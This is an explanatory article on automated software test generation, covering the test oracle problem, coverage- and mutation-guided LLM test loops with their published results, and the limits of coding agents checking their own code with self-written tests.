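# Refining tests by feedback, and whether coding agents can check themselves the same way

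## Tests, expected results and coding agents

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Developers keep their tests in a suite and rerun it whenever the program changes. Tools have long written some of these tests automatically, and many work in a loop. They run the suite, find lines of code that it did not run or small planted errors that it did not detect, and write more tests to cover them. Coding agents now work in a similar loop. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results, repeating these steps until it judges a task done. Often it has written both the code and the tests that it runs on the code.

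### Inputs and oracles

Take an online shop that charges 5 for shipping and nothing for orders of 50 or more, where order totals are always whole numbers. In the programming language Python, the function that works out the charge might look like this:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose the programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=`. This faulty version gives free shipping only on orders above 50. The two versions return the same charge for every order except one of exactly 50, for which the correct version returns 0 and the faulty version returns 5.

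A test of either version has two parts. The first sets up whatever the function needs and calls it with some input. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, call this part the prefix. The second part, the oracle, determines whether the output is right. It is usually an assertion, a line of code that states the expected result, such as `assert shipping(80) == 0`. If the function returns anything other than 0 for an order of 80, the assertion fails and so does the test.

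Choosing a test's inputs is easier to automate than working out its expected results. A tool can find the comparison with 50 in the code, try 49, 50 and 51, and record what comes back. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the subject, Barr, Harman and colleagues reviewed nearly four decades of research into generating inputs automatically and found that none of the advances dealt with checking the resulting behaviour against what it should be. Running the faulty function on an order of 50 shows that it always returns 5, without an error message. It can't show that the shop wanted 0, because that depends on the shop's policy.

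This is the test oracle problem, which asks how to tell a program's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. The term "test oracle" goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle as a partial function from sequences of inputs and observations to true or false. It is partial because it may be undefined for some sequences. They also define an idealised ground-truth oracle, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if the ground-truth oracle also accepts everything it accepts. An assertion that expects 5 for an order of 50 is unsound because it accepts a result that the ground-truth oracle rejects.

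Testers have several ways to get a verdict without knowing the exact answer. The simplest relies on what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle, the general knowledge that crashes and similar failures are nearly always errors. Neither version of the shipping function crashes, so checking for crashes would not tell them apart. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) describes two other methods. A metamorphic relation compares related runs of one program. Here it might require that a larger order never costs more to ship, but both versions meet that requirement. Differential testing runs two programs that should agree and flags any disagreement. It would flag the order of 50 but would not show which version charged the right amount.

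Somebody or something has to supply a test's expected result. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a large language model (LLM) writes the oracle or acts as one, and they argue that trust in an oracle should depend on what one could cite to defend its verdict. A tester who expects 0 for an order of 50 can cite the shop's stated policy, while one who expects 5 can cite only the code. The policy is a specification, a statement of what the program should do, as distinct from what the code does. The two assertions differ only by a digit, so a reader can't tell from their form that one has support independent of the code. Just over half of the reviewed studies had oracles that reach a verdict without a specification. These oracles can be used on the large amount of code that has none, but there is little to support their verdicts when someone disputes them.

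### Guarding the code and questioning it

Developers use the same tests for two jobs that are easy to confuse. In regression testing, they assume the current code is right and use tests to guard it against later changes. In bug finding, they use tests to check whether the current code is right.

Suppose a tool runs the correct version of the shipping function on an order of 50, gets 0, and writes a test that expects 0. Months later, a developer tidies the function and changes `>=` to `>`. The test fails, and the developer learns of the mistake before any customer does. The expected result came only from running the code, and the test caught the mistake because that code happened to be right. Barr and colleagues note that regression testing relies on the assumption, usually left implicit, that the previous version of a program can serve as the oracle for what the program already does.

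When the same procedure is run on the faulty version, the tool observes 5 for an order of 50 and writes a test that expects 5. The test passes now and will fail when someone repairs the function. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) call this the "Regression Only Trap" in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*. If every test has to pass on the current version, no test can catch a bug that version already contains. They think researchers and toolmakers drifted into the trap because of the oracle problem. A tool can answer that problem for any program by treating existing behaviour as correct, without a specification or a person to consult.

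The alternative is to write tests that fail on the current code and then find out whether the test or the code is wrong. This is hard because a failing test shows only that the two disagree. If the shop raises its free shipping threshold from 50 to 60, a test that still expects free shipping at 50 will fail on correct code, and the test will need to be updated.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale trial of a system that generates tests for proposed code changes and looks for those that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Such a test shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is a mistake or an improvement. Deciding that requires knowing the expected behaviour, which Becker and colleagues describe as usually vague and informal, or even unstated. Over about six weeks, they therefore sent 41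 engineers a short message asking whether the observed change was intended. Eight of the cases proved to be real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. The number of cases is small, and the system concentrated on changes that already looked risky, so the rate of about one in five may not carry over to ordinary code. Even after automated filters had removed many false alarms, a person who knew the purpose of the change still had to say which failures mattered.

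### Four kinds of test

To measure how well tests find a fault, researchers need both the faulty program and a correct one. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, obtain the pair by planting faults in real software projects, and they sort each test by its result on the two versions. Their four categories, applied to the shipping function, look like this:

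| Type of test | Example | Correct version (free from 50) | Faulty version (free only above 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Order of 50, expects 0 | Passes | Fails |
| Fault-enforcing | Order of 50, expects 5 | Fails | Passes |
| Weak | Order of 80, expects 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Invalid | Order of 20, expects 0 | Fails | Fails |

The two versions return the same charge for any order other than 50, so a test on one of those orders can only be weak or invalid with respect to this fault, whatever the expected result. For an order of exactly 50, whether the test reveals the fault depends on its oracle. Expecting 0 reveals the fault, while expecting 5 protects it. Asserting only that the charge is "not negative" makes the test weak, because the assertion passes on both versions.

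Loose oracles like this are easy to write by accident. Harman and colleagues give the example of a product record in a database, whose list of suppliers should start out empty. A test checks this with the reasonable-looking assertion `not locs`, where `locs` is the list. In Python, `not locs` is true both for an empty list and for `None`, which here means there is no list, so the test passes even if the code already has a bug that leaves the field as `None`. A stricter assertion, that `locs` is not `None` and has length zero, would expose the bug.

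The labels depend on which fault is being considered. The test on an order of 80 is weak against the fault of mistakenly writing `>` instead of `>=`, but it would catch a change that removed free shipping altogether, so a weak test can still be useful. A fault-enforcing test does harm while the fault remains, because it makes the wrong behaviour look like a requirement, and whoever fixes the function will have to work out why a test that used to pass now fails.

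Outside a study, a developer or an agent has no correct version of the code and sees only whether a test passes on the current one. If that code is faulty, a passing test is either weak or fault-enforcing, and a failing test is either fault-revealing or invalid. This matters for any tool with an acceptance rule, the condition a new test must meet to be kept. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that test generators commonly keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and repair or discard the rest. On faulty code, this rule removes fault-revealing tests along with the invalid ones it is meant to remove.

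### A coding agent's working cycle

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, often called the harness, which carries out the actions the model requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and some instructions. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text so far, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message.

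In this cycle, running tests is one more command whose output the model reads. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, lists six steps the agent might take when asked to "fix the failing tests": run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that, for an ordinary request, the agent stops by default when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. This is why Anthropic stresses tests. Its *Best practices* warns that without a check the agent can run, "looks done" is the only signal available, and the user has to notice every mistake.

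The tests can come from three places. Developers put some in the repository, the project's shared store of code, before the task began. The expectations in these tests come from outside the agent, though Mughal and Bilal caution that tools often treat existing tests as a record of what the code does, and then inherit any faults in those tests. Others come from the user, who may supply examples with known answers or a script that compares the output with a stored correct copy. The rest are self-written tests, which the model that wrote the code also wrote. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes a typical workflow in which the agent implements the specification, writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures, changes the code, and reports that the work is ready.

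Whether an agent's own tests catch a mistake depends a good deal on where the mistake arose. For example, the shop might ask for free shipping "from 50", and the agent might understand the request but type `>` by mistake. If it then tests an order of 50 against the request, it will expect a charge of 0, see the test fail, and repair the function. If it instead took "from 50" to mean "above 50", it will expect a charge of 5, and every test will pass. It may also never think to test an order of 50, and tests on orders of 20 and 80 pass with either version of the function. In all three cases, the agent eventually sees the suite pass and reports that the task is complete.

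There are three views on whether an agent can make its work self-verifying by running and refining its own tests, so that people have good reason to rely on the code without an outside check. The first is that it largely can, because an agent with a check to run can work unattended. Anthropic describes such an agent doing the work, reading the result and repeating until the check passes. The second is that self-written tests repeat the agent's own mistakes. Sion and April argue that when code, tests and expected results all derive from one reading of a specification, they can agree with each other and still all be wrong. The third is that the loop is useful but the expected results must come from outside the agent, either from a person or, as Sion and April propose, from a separate verifier that writes its first tests from the specification before it sees the code.

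## How coverage feedback improves a test suite

Older testing tools that repeatedly run and refine tests most often use coverage as feedback, which is the share of a program that runs when the test suite runs. Line coverage counts lines, while branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so an `if` has two branches, one for true and one for false.

The body of the shipping function has three lines and two branches. A suite whose only test is an order of 80 runs the comparison and `return 0` but never reaches `return 5`, so its line coverage is two thirds and its branch coverage is one half. A coverage tool gets these figures by recording which lines run, so it needs no specification or human input. It also reports which line the suite missed, which a test generator can then target.

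### The loop, step by step

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2024), in *CoverUp*, describe a tool of that name that writes tests for Python programs with a language model. Simplified, its loop looks like this:

```
suite = the existing tests, if any
repeat until the budget runs out or coverage stops rising:
    missed = lines and branches that the suite does not run
    if missed is empty: stop
    for each function that contains missed code:
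        prompt = the function, with its missed lines marked
        up to 3 times:
            test = the model's reply to the prompt
            compile and run the test, measuring coverage
            if it does not compile, or it fails:
                prompt = the error message, and a request to fix the test
            else if it runs no missed code:
                prompt = the lines still missed, and a request to reach them
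            else:                  # ACCEPTANCE RULE: the test passes on the
                add test to suite  # present code and adds coverage
                go to the next function
```

The first prompt contains a short piece of code, typically one function, and puts line numbers only on the lines involved in missing coverage. When the prompt instead gave just the number of the first line, the resulting tests did not improve coverage. The model can also request the definition of any name in the excerpt, for example to see what arguments a class needs.

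If the test fails, CoverUp sends the error message back to the model. In one case, the model's test expected a length of 11, but the program returned 13. CoverUp asked the model to correct the test, and the model replied with a usable one. When expected and actual results differ like this, CoverUp always treats the test as wrong. This suits regression testing, but if the code is faulty, it can replace a correct expectation with a wrong one.

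Some tests pass only by luck. One test checked a randomly chosen blood type against a list in which the model had written "0+" and "0-" with a zero, while the program used the letter O, so it failed only when the blood type was O+ or O-. CoverUp therefore runs each new test several times before keeping it. By default, it also runs tests in isolation, because a test may change or delete data that other tests need.

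Repair accounts for a good part of the result. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger found that 60% of successful tests came from the first prompt, 27% from the second and 12% from the third. They also ran the whole process three times, starting each later run from the suite the previous one had produced. Combined line and branch coverage reached 49.5% after the first run, 56.7% after the second and 60.3% after the third. Each run added less than the one before, so such tools need a rule for when to stop.

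### From search to language models

The first widely used tools of this kind did not use language models. EvoSuite, introduced in 2011, writes tests for Java, and Pynguin does the same for Python. Both use search-based testing, which starts with random tests, changes them at random, and favours the versions that cover more code. This works well when many inputs reach a line. Chu and colleagues point out that it may take a great many trials to reach a line that needs an input in a particular format, such as a valid IP address, or an object that only a precise sequence of calls can create. The search can also stall when successive changes follow the same path through the program.

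CodaMosa, published in 2023, added a language model to Pynguin's search. When coverage stops rising, it prompts the model for a test, which becomes a new starting point for the search. ChatUniTest, a tool for Java, dropped the search. The model writes the tests, and the tool sends back compilation errors for repair, but not the lines the tests missed. CoverUp sends the model both errors and missed lines in one conversation.

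Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger compared CoverUp with CodaMosa on 425 Python modules, a collection on which Pynguin struggles. With both tools using GPT-4o, CoverUp covered 60% of lines and branches and CodaMosa 45%. A stripped-down CoverUp, which asked GPT-4o for tests to run all the code but gave it no feedback or extra context, covered 34%. Since the model was the same, the 26-point difference between the two versions of CoverUp comes from the feedback and extra context. Model calls cost $399 for the full version and $75 for the stripped-down one.

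### A chain of filters at Meta

A company that adds generated tests to its own code has to be stricter about what it keeps. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe TestGen-LLM, which extends test classes that Meta's engineers have already written. (A test class is a file of related tests.) The tool has no repair step. It generates many candidates and passes them through a chain of filters, each of which discards whatever fails. After a first trial with Instagram engineers, and before deploying it more widely, Alshahwan and colleagues evaluated it on 86 test classes from two Instagram products:

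| Filter | A test survives if | Test classes with at least one survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Build | It compiles within the app | 75% |
| Pass | It passes on all of five runs | 57% |
| Coverage | It runs a line that the existing tests do not | 25% |

The paper's abstract gives these percentages as shares of test cases, but the results section counts classes. The survival rate for single tests is far lower. In actual use on Facebook and Instagram code, about 4% of some 32,500 attempts to generate a test got through all the filters. The last filter removed many passing tests because they only repeated what the engineers' tests already did, which suggests that getting a test to pass was often easier than getting it to add something new.

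Alshahwan and colleagues acknowledge that a failing test may have found a bug, but they discard it because a wrong assertion is more likely. The tool's tests therefore serve only for regression testing.

Engineers still reviewed the surviving tests, and across three events in late 2023 they accepted 73% of the improvements. Most improvements were small. Of the 17 tests the tool contributed at the first event, one covered 1,326 extra lines and six covered one extra line each, with a median of 2.5. An engineer rejected one of the 17 because the model had left a "TODO" note in place of an assertion. That test had passed every filter because it ran a method that no other test had run. A test that has no assertion can pass the filters if it adds coverage and the code doesn't crash.

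### Compilation errors and missed lines

The loop gives the model two kinds of feedback: what went wrong when the test was compiled or run, and which lines the test missed. In *YATE*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much each contributes. Their tool, also called YATE, generates tests for Java, where a single call to a nonexistent method can stop a whole test file from compiling.

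An error message often doesn't contain enough information to fix the error. One class in the YATE study needs two objects from other files before a test can create it, and one of those is an interface, which can only be used through a class that implements it. A model that has seen only the class under test will probably guess wrong. YATE searches the project for the missing definitions and adds them to the prompt. It first repairs imports, then supplies the constructors of the objects the test needs, then the correct form of any method the test calls wrongly, and finally the code of other methods that the class relies on.

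Once a test compiles, YATE repairs its assertions, in simple cases by replacing the expected value with the one the program returned. It then reports missed branches to the model for a single further round. Konstantinou and colleagues weakened each part in turn and averaged the results over six projects. The full tool reached 52% branch coverage, compared with 47% without the coverage step and 37% when plain error messages replaced the search for missing definitions. They conclude that compilation feedback matters more than coverage feedback and suggest that coverage feedback alone can mislead. If a line stays unreached because the test for it never compiled, telling the model again that the line is unreached does not help.

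The comparison is slightly uneven because they removed the coverage step completely but kept a simpler form of compilation repair. This makes the result for compilation stronger. In a similar experiment on CoverUp, removing error repair also had the larger effect. It lowered combined coverage by 16 points, while removing all coverage information lowered it by only 1.5.

Coverage information made a larger difference in later runs. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger measured the share of generated test functions that added coverage in each of three runs. With coverage information in the prompt, the share stayed between 62% and 67%. Without it, the share fell from 51% in the first run to 29% in the second and 12% in the third. Early on, almost any working test covers something new, so coverage information makes little difference. Later, a model without it mostly writes tests for code that the suite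 already covers. Without coverage information, the model produced over 50% more test functions in total but still ended with slightly lower coverage.

With GPT-4o mini, YATE reached 65% line coverage on average, compared with 33% when the same model was prompted one class at a time and given only error messages for repair. Konstantinou and colleagues also compared YATE with CoverUp and three other tools that use language models. HITS has the model split each method into smaller blocks and write tests for each block, SymPrompt asks the model for a test of each path through a method, and TestSpark adds related parent classes to the prompt.

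| Tool | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestSpark | 24.7% | 20.2% | 7,963 |
| CoverUp | 45.6% | 36.4% | 12,264 |
| SymPrompt | 47.9% | 38.5% | 8,413 |
| HITS | 48.2% | 42.9% | 23,865 |
| YATE, one class at a time | 64.9% | 52.3% | 4,296 |
| YATE, one method at a time | 69.2% | 60.2% | 21,249 |

Working one class at a time, YATE covered more code than CoverUp with about a third of the requests. The other tools' scores call for some caution because Konstantinou and colleagues ran versions built into ChatUniTest, and CoverUp was designed for Python. In the same study, plain prompting one method at a time reached 51% line coverage, more than any of the four rival tools, mainly because it produced many more tests. YATE's lead in line coverage over plain prompting one class at a time varied by model, from 32 percentage points with GPT-4o mini to 10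 with DeepSeek V3 and 5 with GPT-4.1.

### The coverage plateau

Even with good repair, coverage rises quickly at first and then flattens. The remaining lines need unusual inputs, and the model keeps proposing tests that run code the suite has already covered. Researchers call this the coverage plateau. *TestWeaver* (Le, Van et al., 2026) followed CoverUp through 120 prompts on one complicated Python module of more than 550 lines. Coverage did not rise in 69 of those prompts, and the longest flat stretch lasted about 30 prompts. CoverUp reached 63% line coverage at the 98th prompt and stayed there.

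They blame models' poor ability to predict what a program will do without running it, and CoverUp's follow-up prompts, which list all the missed lines but don't include the reason the last test failed to reach them. Some of those lines may even be impossible to reach together. For example, a single call of the shipping function can't run both `return 0` and `return 5`.

To illustrate the first problem, Le and colleagues wrote a short function that computes a score from a list of numbers. One line in it runs only if the list has at least four numbers, the score is divisible by 5, the numbers are not in ascending order, and no number appears more than twice. They asked GPT-4o for a test that would reach this line. It proposed the list 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, and its explanation contained three errors: it put the score at 19, treated 19 as divisible by 5, and described the list as unsorted.

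Their remedy is to show the model less code. A backward slice starts from the target line and keeps only the statements that can affect whether that line runs. Here the slice keeps the calculation of the score and the conditions that guard the line, and drops the code for other paths. The model's tests reached the line in 9 of 100 trials with the full function and in all 100 trials with the slice.

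Le and colleagues chose this single function to make the point, and the average effect on real projects is much smaller. TestWeaver, the tool they built on the idea, reached 62% line coverage with slices and 58% without them. The tool then shows the model a near miss for each line still unreached, which is an existing test that got as far as the nearest condition guarding the line. It runs this test, writes the value of each variable into the slice as a comment, and prompts the model to explain why the test missed the line and to write one that reaches it. This raised line coverage from 62% to 68%. When Le and colleagues used a randomly chosen test instead of the near miss, coverage reached 65%, so about half of that gain came from choosing the right test.

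On the same collection of projects, with DeepSeek V3 for every tool, CoverUp reached 61% line coverage and CodaMosa 46%. CoverUp reached its 61% in less than half an hour, at a cost of $4.24. By the end of the 4.5-hour run, its total cost had risen to $48.42 but its coverage had not increased, which is why a loop needs to recognise a plateau.

Another way past a plateau is to calculate the input. To reach `return 5` in the shipping function, the order has to be below 50, and a program called a constraint solver can find such a number. *NeuroTestGen* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) translates the conditions along a missed path into a form a solver can handle and gives the resulting values to the model as a hint. If no values satisfy the conditions, it treats the path as impossible and does not prompt the model for it. The solver handles only paths that depend purely on numbers, about a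 fifth of those in the paper's 14 Java projects. For the rest, *NeuroTestGen* prompts a language model to suggest inputs and another model to check them.

They compared their solver-based tool with Panta, an earlier loop that shows the model which paths the tests have missed. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, branch coverage was 65% for Panta and 71% for their tool. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 87% and 89%. Changing the model raised Panta's coverage by 22 points, far more than changing the method did. Most of the tool comparisons in this section used models from 2024 and early 2025, and much of the plateau in their results seems to have come from those models' difficulty in following code.

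Some coverage gaps remain with any model. Zhang and colleagues note that their coverage tool counts unreachable code as uncovered. They also found a path for which the model wrote a test with the right input but used `assertFalse` instead of `assertTrue`. Three rounds of repair did not fix the assertion, so the loop dropped the test and the path stayed uncovered. A wrong expected result can therefore reduce coverage, even though coverage measures only which code runs.

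### Full coverage of the shipping function

The correct shipping function is too simple to cause a plateau. Suppose the loop starts with no tests, and the model first proposes a test with an order of 80 and an expected charge of 0. The test passes and runs new code, so the loop keeps it. The coverage tool then reports that `return 5` has not run. The model proposes a second test with an order of 30 and an expected charge of 5, which also passes and adds coverage. Every line and both branches have now run, so the loop stops.

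Coverage would be just as complete if both tests asserted only that the charge is not negative. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a function that must sort a list without altering the original. A test that checks only the sorted result can run every line without checking that the original list is unchanged.

The shipping function's tests have exact assertions, but neither uses an order of 50, so both will still pass if someone later changes `>=` to `>`. Letting the loop run longer would not help. If the model proposed a test with an order of 50 and an expected charge of 0, that test would run only the comparison and `return 0`, which the order of 80 has already covered. Because it adds no coverage, the loop would discard it under the acceptance rule, even though it is the one test that could catch the mistake.

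## How surviving mutants improve a test suite

Mutation testing provides a reason to keep the test that the coverage rule discarded. A tool makes mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate change each, and runs the test suite on every copy. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant survives if every test passes.

One mutant of the correct shipping function has `>` in place of `>=`. It survives the two tests that the coverage loop kept, which use orders of 30 and 80. The test with an order of 50 and an expected charge of 0 kills it, so a loop that counts killed mutants will keep that test.

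### Why planted faults might stand in for real ones

A planted fault is useful only if the tests that detect it also detect mistakes programmers make. The researchers who developed mutation testing in the late 1970s relied on two assumptions to connect planted faults to real mistakes. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) calls one the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or close to a correct one.

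In their formal version, a set of test inputs for a program P must meet two conditions. P must return the right result on every test input, and every program close to P must either behave identically to P on all possible inputs or return a different result from P on at least one test input. Suppose both conditions are met. If the hypothesis holds, either P or some nearby program Q is correct. If Q is correct, then Q and P both return the right result on every test input. By the second condition, they must then behave identically on all possible inputs, so P is correct too.

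This argument works only if someone knows the correct results. If a tool instead uses whatever P returns as the expected result, the first condition holds automatically, and the argument no longer shows that P is correct.

The other assumption keeps the number of mutants manageable. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, which they called the coupling effect. If it holds, a tool can plant one fault at a time and ignore the enormous number of combinations. Suppose a version of the shipping function contains `>` instead of `>=` and also returns 0 where it should return 5. The function now returns 0 for every order, which hides the first fault on an order of 50. The test with an order of 30 still expects 5, so it catches the combination.

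Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, simple programs that list which actions to take under which conditions. The number of possible inputs doubles with each added condition, but two tests per table entry are enough to rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions. The proof requires each rule in the table to lead to a different set of actions. Without that requirement, Budd and colleagues found two tables that behave differently but give the same results on a set of tests that kills every mutant of one of them. For ordinary programs, researchers therefore need to check the coupling effect by experiment.

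### Operators, scores and equivalent mutants

Traditional tools make mutants with mutation operators, which are fixed rules for changing code. MutPy, a tool for Python, has operators that replace one comparison with another, swap `and` for `or`, or turn `break` into `continue`. PITest, a tool for Java, has one that moves a boundary by changing `<` to `<=`.

Here are five possible mutants of the shipping function and their results on three tests:

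| Change to the correct function | Order of 30, expects 5 | Order of 80, expects 0 | Order of 50, expects 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total >= 50` becomes `total < 50` | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| `return 5` becomes `return 0` | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| `total >= 50` becomes `total > 50` | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| `total >= 50` becomes `total > 49` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

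The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills:

```
mutation score = number of mutants killed / total number of mutants
```

The tests with orders of 30 and 80 kill three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. Adding the order of 50 raises the score to 80%. No test can kill the last mutant, because order totals are whole numbers, and a whole number is above 49 exactly when it is at least 50. This is called an equivalent mutant because it behaves the same as the original even though its code differs. Some researchers leave equivalent mutants out of the total, which would make the final score 100%.

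The score also depends on which mutants the tool makes. Changing 50 to 49 but keeping `>=` would produce a mutant that gives free shipping on an order of 49. All three tests would pass on it, so killing it would take a fourth test.

No tool can identify every equivalent mutant. Budd and colleagues explain why with a short proof. Suppose a tool could always produce tests that kill every mutant except the equivalent ones. Anyone could then check whether a mutant is equivalent by running those tests on it and seeing whether any fail. But no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so no such tool exists. A loop may use many prompts on a mutant that no test can kill, so it needs a limit on attempts.

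### From a survivor to a new test

A surviving mutant tells a language model more than an unreached line does, because it shows a specific wrong program that the tests accept. In outline, the loop looks like this:

```
suite = the existing tests, or a first set from the model
repeat until the score stops rising or the budget runs out:
    survivors = the mutants on which every test passes
    if survivors is empty: stop
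    for each mutant in survivors:
        prompt = the function, the suite, the mutant, and a request
                 for a test that detects the fault
        test = the model's reply, repaired if it fails on the function
        if test passes on the function and fails on the mutant:
            add test to suite          # ACCEPTANCE RULE
```

Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) introduced MuTAP, an early tool of this kind for Python, in *Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing*. MuTAP shows the model one surviving mutant at a time, tells it that the current tests miss the fault, and asks it to "provide a new test case to detect the fault in prior code". Because a test written for one mutant often kills others, MuTAP reruns the suite on the mutants before choosing the next survivor. At the end, it removes assertions that do not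 raise the mutation score.

Before counting kills, MuTAP runs each test on the original function. If an assertion expects the wrong value, MuTAP replaces that value with the one the function returned. Without this repair, the test would fail on every mutant and seem to detect them all. As with CoverUp's repairs, the replacement is safe only when the function is correct.

MuTAP was tested on 164 short programming problems with 1,260 mutants. With Llama 2 as the model and two worked examples in the prompt, the repaired tests killed 1,073 mutants before the model was given any surviving mutants and 1,179 afterwards. Pynguin, the search-based tool, killed 649. In a second experiment, MuTAP generated tests from correct solutions to five programming assignments, and these tests were run on 1,710 faulty student submissions. They detected 1,512 of the faulty submissions before mutation feedback and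 1,623 after it. The student mistakes were real, but five assignments cover only a narrow range of programs.

### MUTGEN

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, describe MUTGEN, which writes tests for Java. PITest makes the mutants and reports which ones the current tests kill, which survive, and which sit on lines that no test runs. MUTGEN then builds a prompt from the following:

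- a summary of the function in one to three sentences, which the model has written beforehand
- the function's code without its comments
- a list of mutants with the line, the kind of change, the altered statement and the present status of each
- an instruction to analyse the survivors and write tests that look very different from the existing ones

MUTGEN removes the comments because they sometimes mislead the model. For example, the comment on a function that checks whether a date is valid begins "You have to write a function", which can prompt the model to write the function again instead of testing it.

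One mutant of the same function has a boundary fault much like the one in the shipping function. For months with 30 days, the original rejects days below 1, but the mutant also rejects day 1, so it refuses 1 April. The model tended to test day 0, which both versions reject, and days from 2 upwards, which both accept. With the mutants in the prompt, its first set of 13 tests killed 70% of the function's 30 mutants, and after two rounds the tests killed all of them. Tests written from a plain prompt killed 53%, and this did not change through four rounds.

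Wang and colleagues tested MUTGEN on 104 functions from HumanEval-Java, a set of short programming problems, and 100 harder ones from published solutions to LeetCode exercises. They used Llama 3.3, allowed one round of generation, and averaged the results over three runs:

| Tool | HumanEval-Java: line coverage | HumanEval-Java: mutation score | LeetCode: line coverage | LeetCode: mutation score |
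|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 95.6% | 69.5% | 99.0% | 58.9% |
| Plain prompt | 96.2% | 77.9% | 96.3% | 69.9% |
| MUTGEN | 98.3% | 89.5% | 98.4% | 89.1% |

The three tools differ by less than 3 points in line coverage but by 20 to 30 points in mutation score. In one extreme case, the model's tests ran every line and branch of a function but killed only 4% of its mutants. The averages leave out functions on which both EvoSuite and MUTGEN killed every mutant, so they cover the harder functions in each set. But each function stands alone in its own class, so the model didn't face the missing definitions that cause trouble in large projects.

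The mutants account for only part of MUTGEN's performance. When Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time, the summaries had the largest effect on the final score, ahead of the repair step and the mutation feedback. The repair step tells the model to replace a wrong expected value with the value the code returned, and to swap `assertTrue` and `assertFalse` when such an assertion fails. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes the original code is correct. The step repaired about half of the failing tests. When the researchers checked 50 of the remaining failures by hand, they found a wrong assertion or expected result in 74% of them.

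After four rounds, MUTGEN had killed 93% of the mutants in HumanEval-Java and 95% in the LeetCode set. Some of the surviving mutants in HumanEval-Java delete a call to a method with no return value. Such a call may not affect the function's output, so a test that checks only the output can miss the deletion. Other mutants were in dead code, which no test can reach.

### Faults chosen for a purpose

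Mutation operators don't depend on what a program is for. They produce far more mutants of a large codebase than a company can practically run, and many of those don't resemble anything a developer would write. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) lists these problems among the barriers that kept companies from using mutation testing widely during its first five decades. Meta instead has a language model write a small number of mutants about one particular concern.

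Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe the system, called ACH, and its use on privacy faults. It uses three prompts. One gives the model a class, its tests and an example of an earlier privacy fault, and asks for a version of the class with similar bugs. Another asks whether the two versions always behave the same. The last asks for tests that pass on the original and fail on the mutant. Over about two months in late 2024, ACH produced the following from the code of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and other Meta products:

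| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes examined | 10,795 |
| Mutants generated | 31,677 |
| Mutants that compiled and survived the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants that the model judged different from the original | 4,660 |
| New tests that killed a mutant | 571 |

Of the 571 tests, 277 covered no new lines, so a rule that kept only tests that add coverage would have discarded nearly half of them. The coverage-based TestGen-LLM wrote tests for 32% of classes but killed only 2.4% of the mutants, while ACH wrote tests for 5% of classes and killed 15%. ACH had an advantage because it was given the mutants, but the comparison shows that tests written for coverage rarely happen to detect this kind of fault.

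Engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for privacy, they judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely about it. They accepted many others because they covered an awkward special case or added coverage of important code. Acceptance also varied by team, from 56% at WhatsApp to 90% at Messenger, so the overall rate partly reflects local habits. The engineers didn't have to review any mutants, which removes much of the work that equivalent mutants create for people. An equivalent mutant never leads to a test, so it wastes only computing time.

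When the model called a mutant equivalent, it was right 79% of the time, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. In most of these, the model that wrote the mutant had left the code unchanged and added a comment announcing a bug, which misled the model checking for equivalence. After the researchers stripped the added comments and automatically removed identical copies, the two figures rose to 95% and 96%. Foster and colleagues attribute the higher figures mainly to the mutants, nearly all of which were either obviously different from the original code or obviously the same.

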